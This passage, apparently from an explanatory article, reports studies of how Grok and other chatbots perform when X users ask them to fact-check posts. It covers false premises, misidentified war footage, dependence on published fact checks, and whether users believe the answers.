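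Scores fell much further when the question contained a false premise. When the researchers changed a fact in the question, models that had scored between 88% and 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Asking Grok "is this true?" signals doubt, but asking it to explain a false post may not, so a request to explain could be more likely to get an answer that assumes the post is true.

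Most errors (71.5%) came from searching, because the model found nothing relevant or relied on a source with different details. When it found the right page, it usually gave the right answer. So the age of a story matters less than whether someone has already reported the fact. Reporters had done so for every question in this test, but they haven't for many of the posts that people ask Grok about.

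### Pictures and videos from wars

War footage is harder to check because the bot must often identify an image before anyone else has. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, examined about 130,000 posts from 12 to 15 June 2025 in which Grok discussed the conflict between Israel and Iran. Nearly half dealt with misinformation or verification.

An AI-generated video that seemed to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at the airport. Some replies placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran instead, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

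Whether a user got the right answer therefore depended partly on luck. If the replies varied at random, someone who asked twice would have received conflicting answers about 43% of the time. The conflict would have been a useful warning, but a person who asks once and gets a confident reply never sees it. Grok began to cite the note within about a minute of the first sign of it, and cited it 67 times to say that the video was fake. A few later replies still called the footage real.

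The problem persisted in newer models. Between February and mid-2026, the British charity Full Fact put questions to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) just before publishing its own fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Its list has 33 entries from before the fact checks were published, and 27 of those concern a picture or video. For example, Grok misidentified footage of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

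An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, and one entry may cover several chatbots. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that giving the model a link to a post is different from giving it the image. Google said its current website consistently debunked the same claims. However, by the time Google checked, the website could probably find Full Fact's articles.

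Publishing a fact check often fixed the chatbots' answers. For instance, all the models that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight corrected themselves afterwards. But Full Fact still found six errors after publication. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

The bots can depend heavily on a few fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracked how often Grok mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh before and during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Mentions rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second, and reached 560 in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April.

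Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key videos to the school, and Grok repeated Factnameh's findings to people who asked. In this case, the bot helped rebut claims that genuine evidence was fake.

ASL19 counted only replies that cited Factnameh, so its figures don't show how often Grok was right about the war. It also notes that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. The figures do suggest that one small newsroom can correct thousands of readers it would never reach directly, if the bots can read its work. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block AI systems from their websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they do.

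### Doubts about true posts

People ask about true claims as well as false ones. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Counting each request separately lowers the figure to 46.9%, because posts it judged false drew more requests. The public seems to expect roughly this share. In a survey of 1,000 Americans in September 2026, the median guess for the share of "true" answers was between 45% and 54%.

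Confirming true claims can make people's beliefs more accurate, as human fact checks did in DeVerna and colleagues' 2024 experiment, but professional fact-checkers seldom confirm them. According to Wack and Warren, only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and confirmed the claim in 73.7% of its checks. The low share elsewhere may therefore reflect how fact-checkers choose their subjects more than what people want to know.

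Only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a Community Note, and 84.4% had no proposed note. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts. X doesn't display these notes, but raters called them helpful more often than notes that disputed a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%).

People also ask Grok about true posts, and it can wrongly confirm their doubts. If Perplexity's judgements are correct, about 20% of the claims Grok rated "false" were true, and about 16% of those it rated "true" were false. These figures are rough because Perplexity may have been wrong instead. Among the posts that received a mixed verdict from Grok and that Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity judged 60% to be accurate. Readers who took a mixed verdict to mean "false" would therefore often be wrong, as with ChatGPT 3.5's "unsure" answers.

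### Asking and believing

The requests show that many people want quick fact checks, but not what they do with the answers. X doesn't record what people believed before asking or after reading the reply, and at least half of the replies got no response. Evidence that such answers change beliefs comes from experiments, including the one by Renault and colleagues.

Some people who ask may not be in doubt. Wack and Warren had Claude classify the requests, and it labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or not really questions. A user might tag Grok to mock the author or to win an argument in front of others. Someone who already thinks a post is false and welcomes Grok's agreement hasn't deferred to Grok, but the exchange looks the same as one where Grok changed someone's mind.

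People who accept an answer also often have little to check it against. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Quotations from sources helped inexperienced people judge claims better in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, but most of Grok's readers would have had to find such evidence themselves. X's public data don't show how many tried to do so.

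The fake airport video shows how hard it is to tell from public threads whether people defer to a chatbot's answers. The man who posted the video insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, its answer was that the video was "likely fabricated". Users went on asking Grok about it hundreds of times. They may have distrusted that answer, wanted a different one or never seen it.
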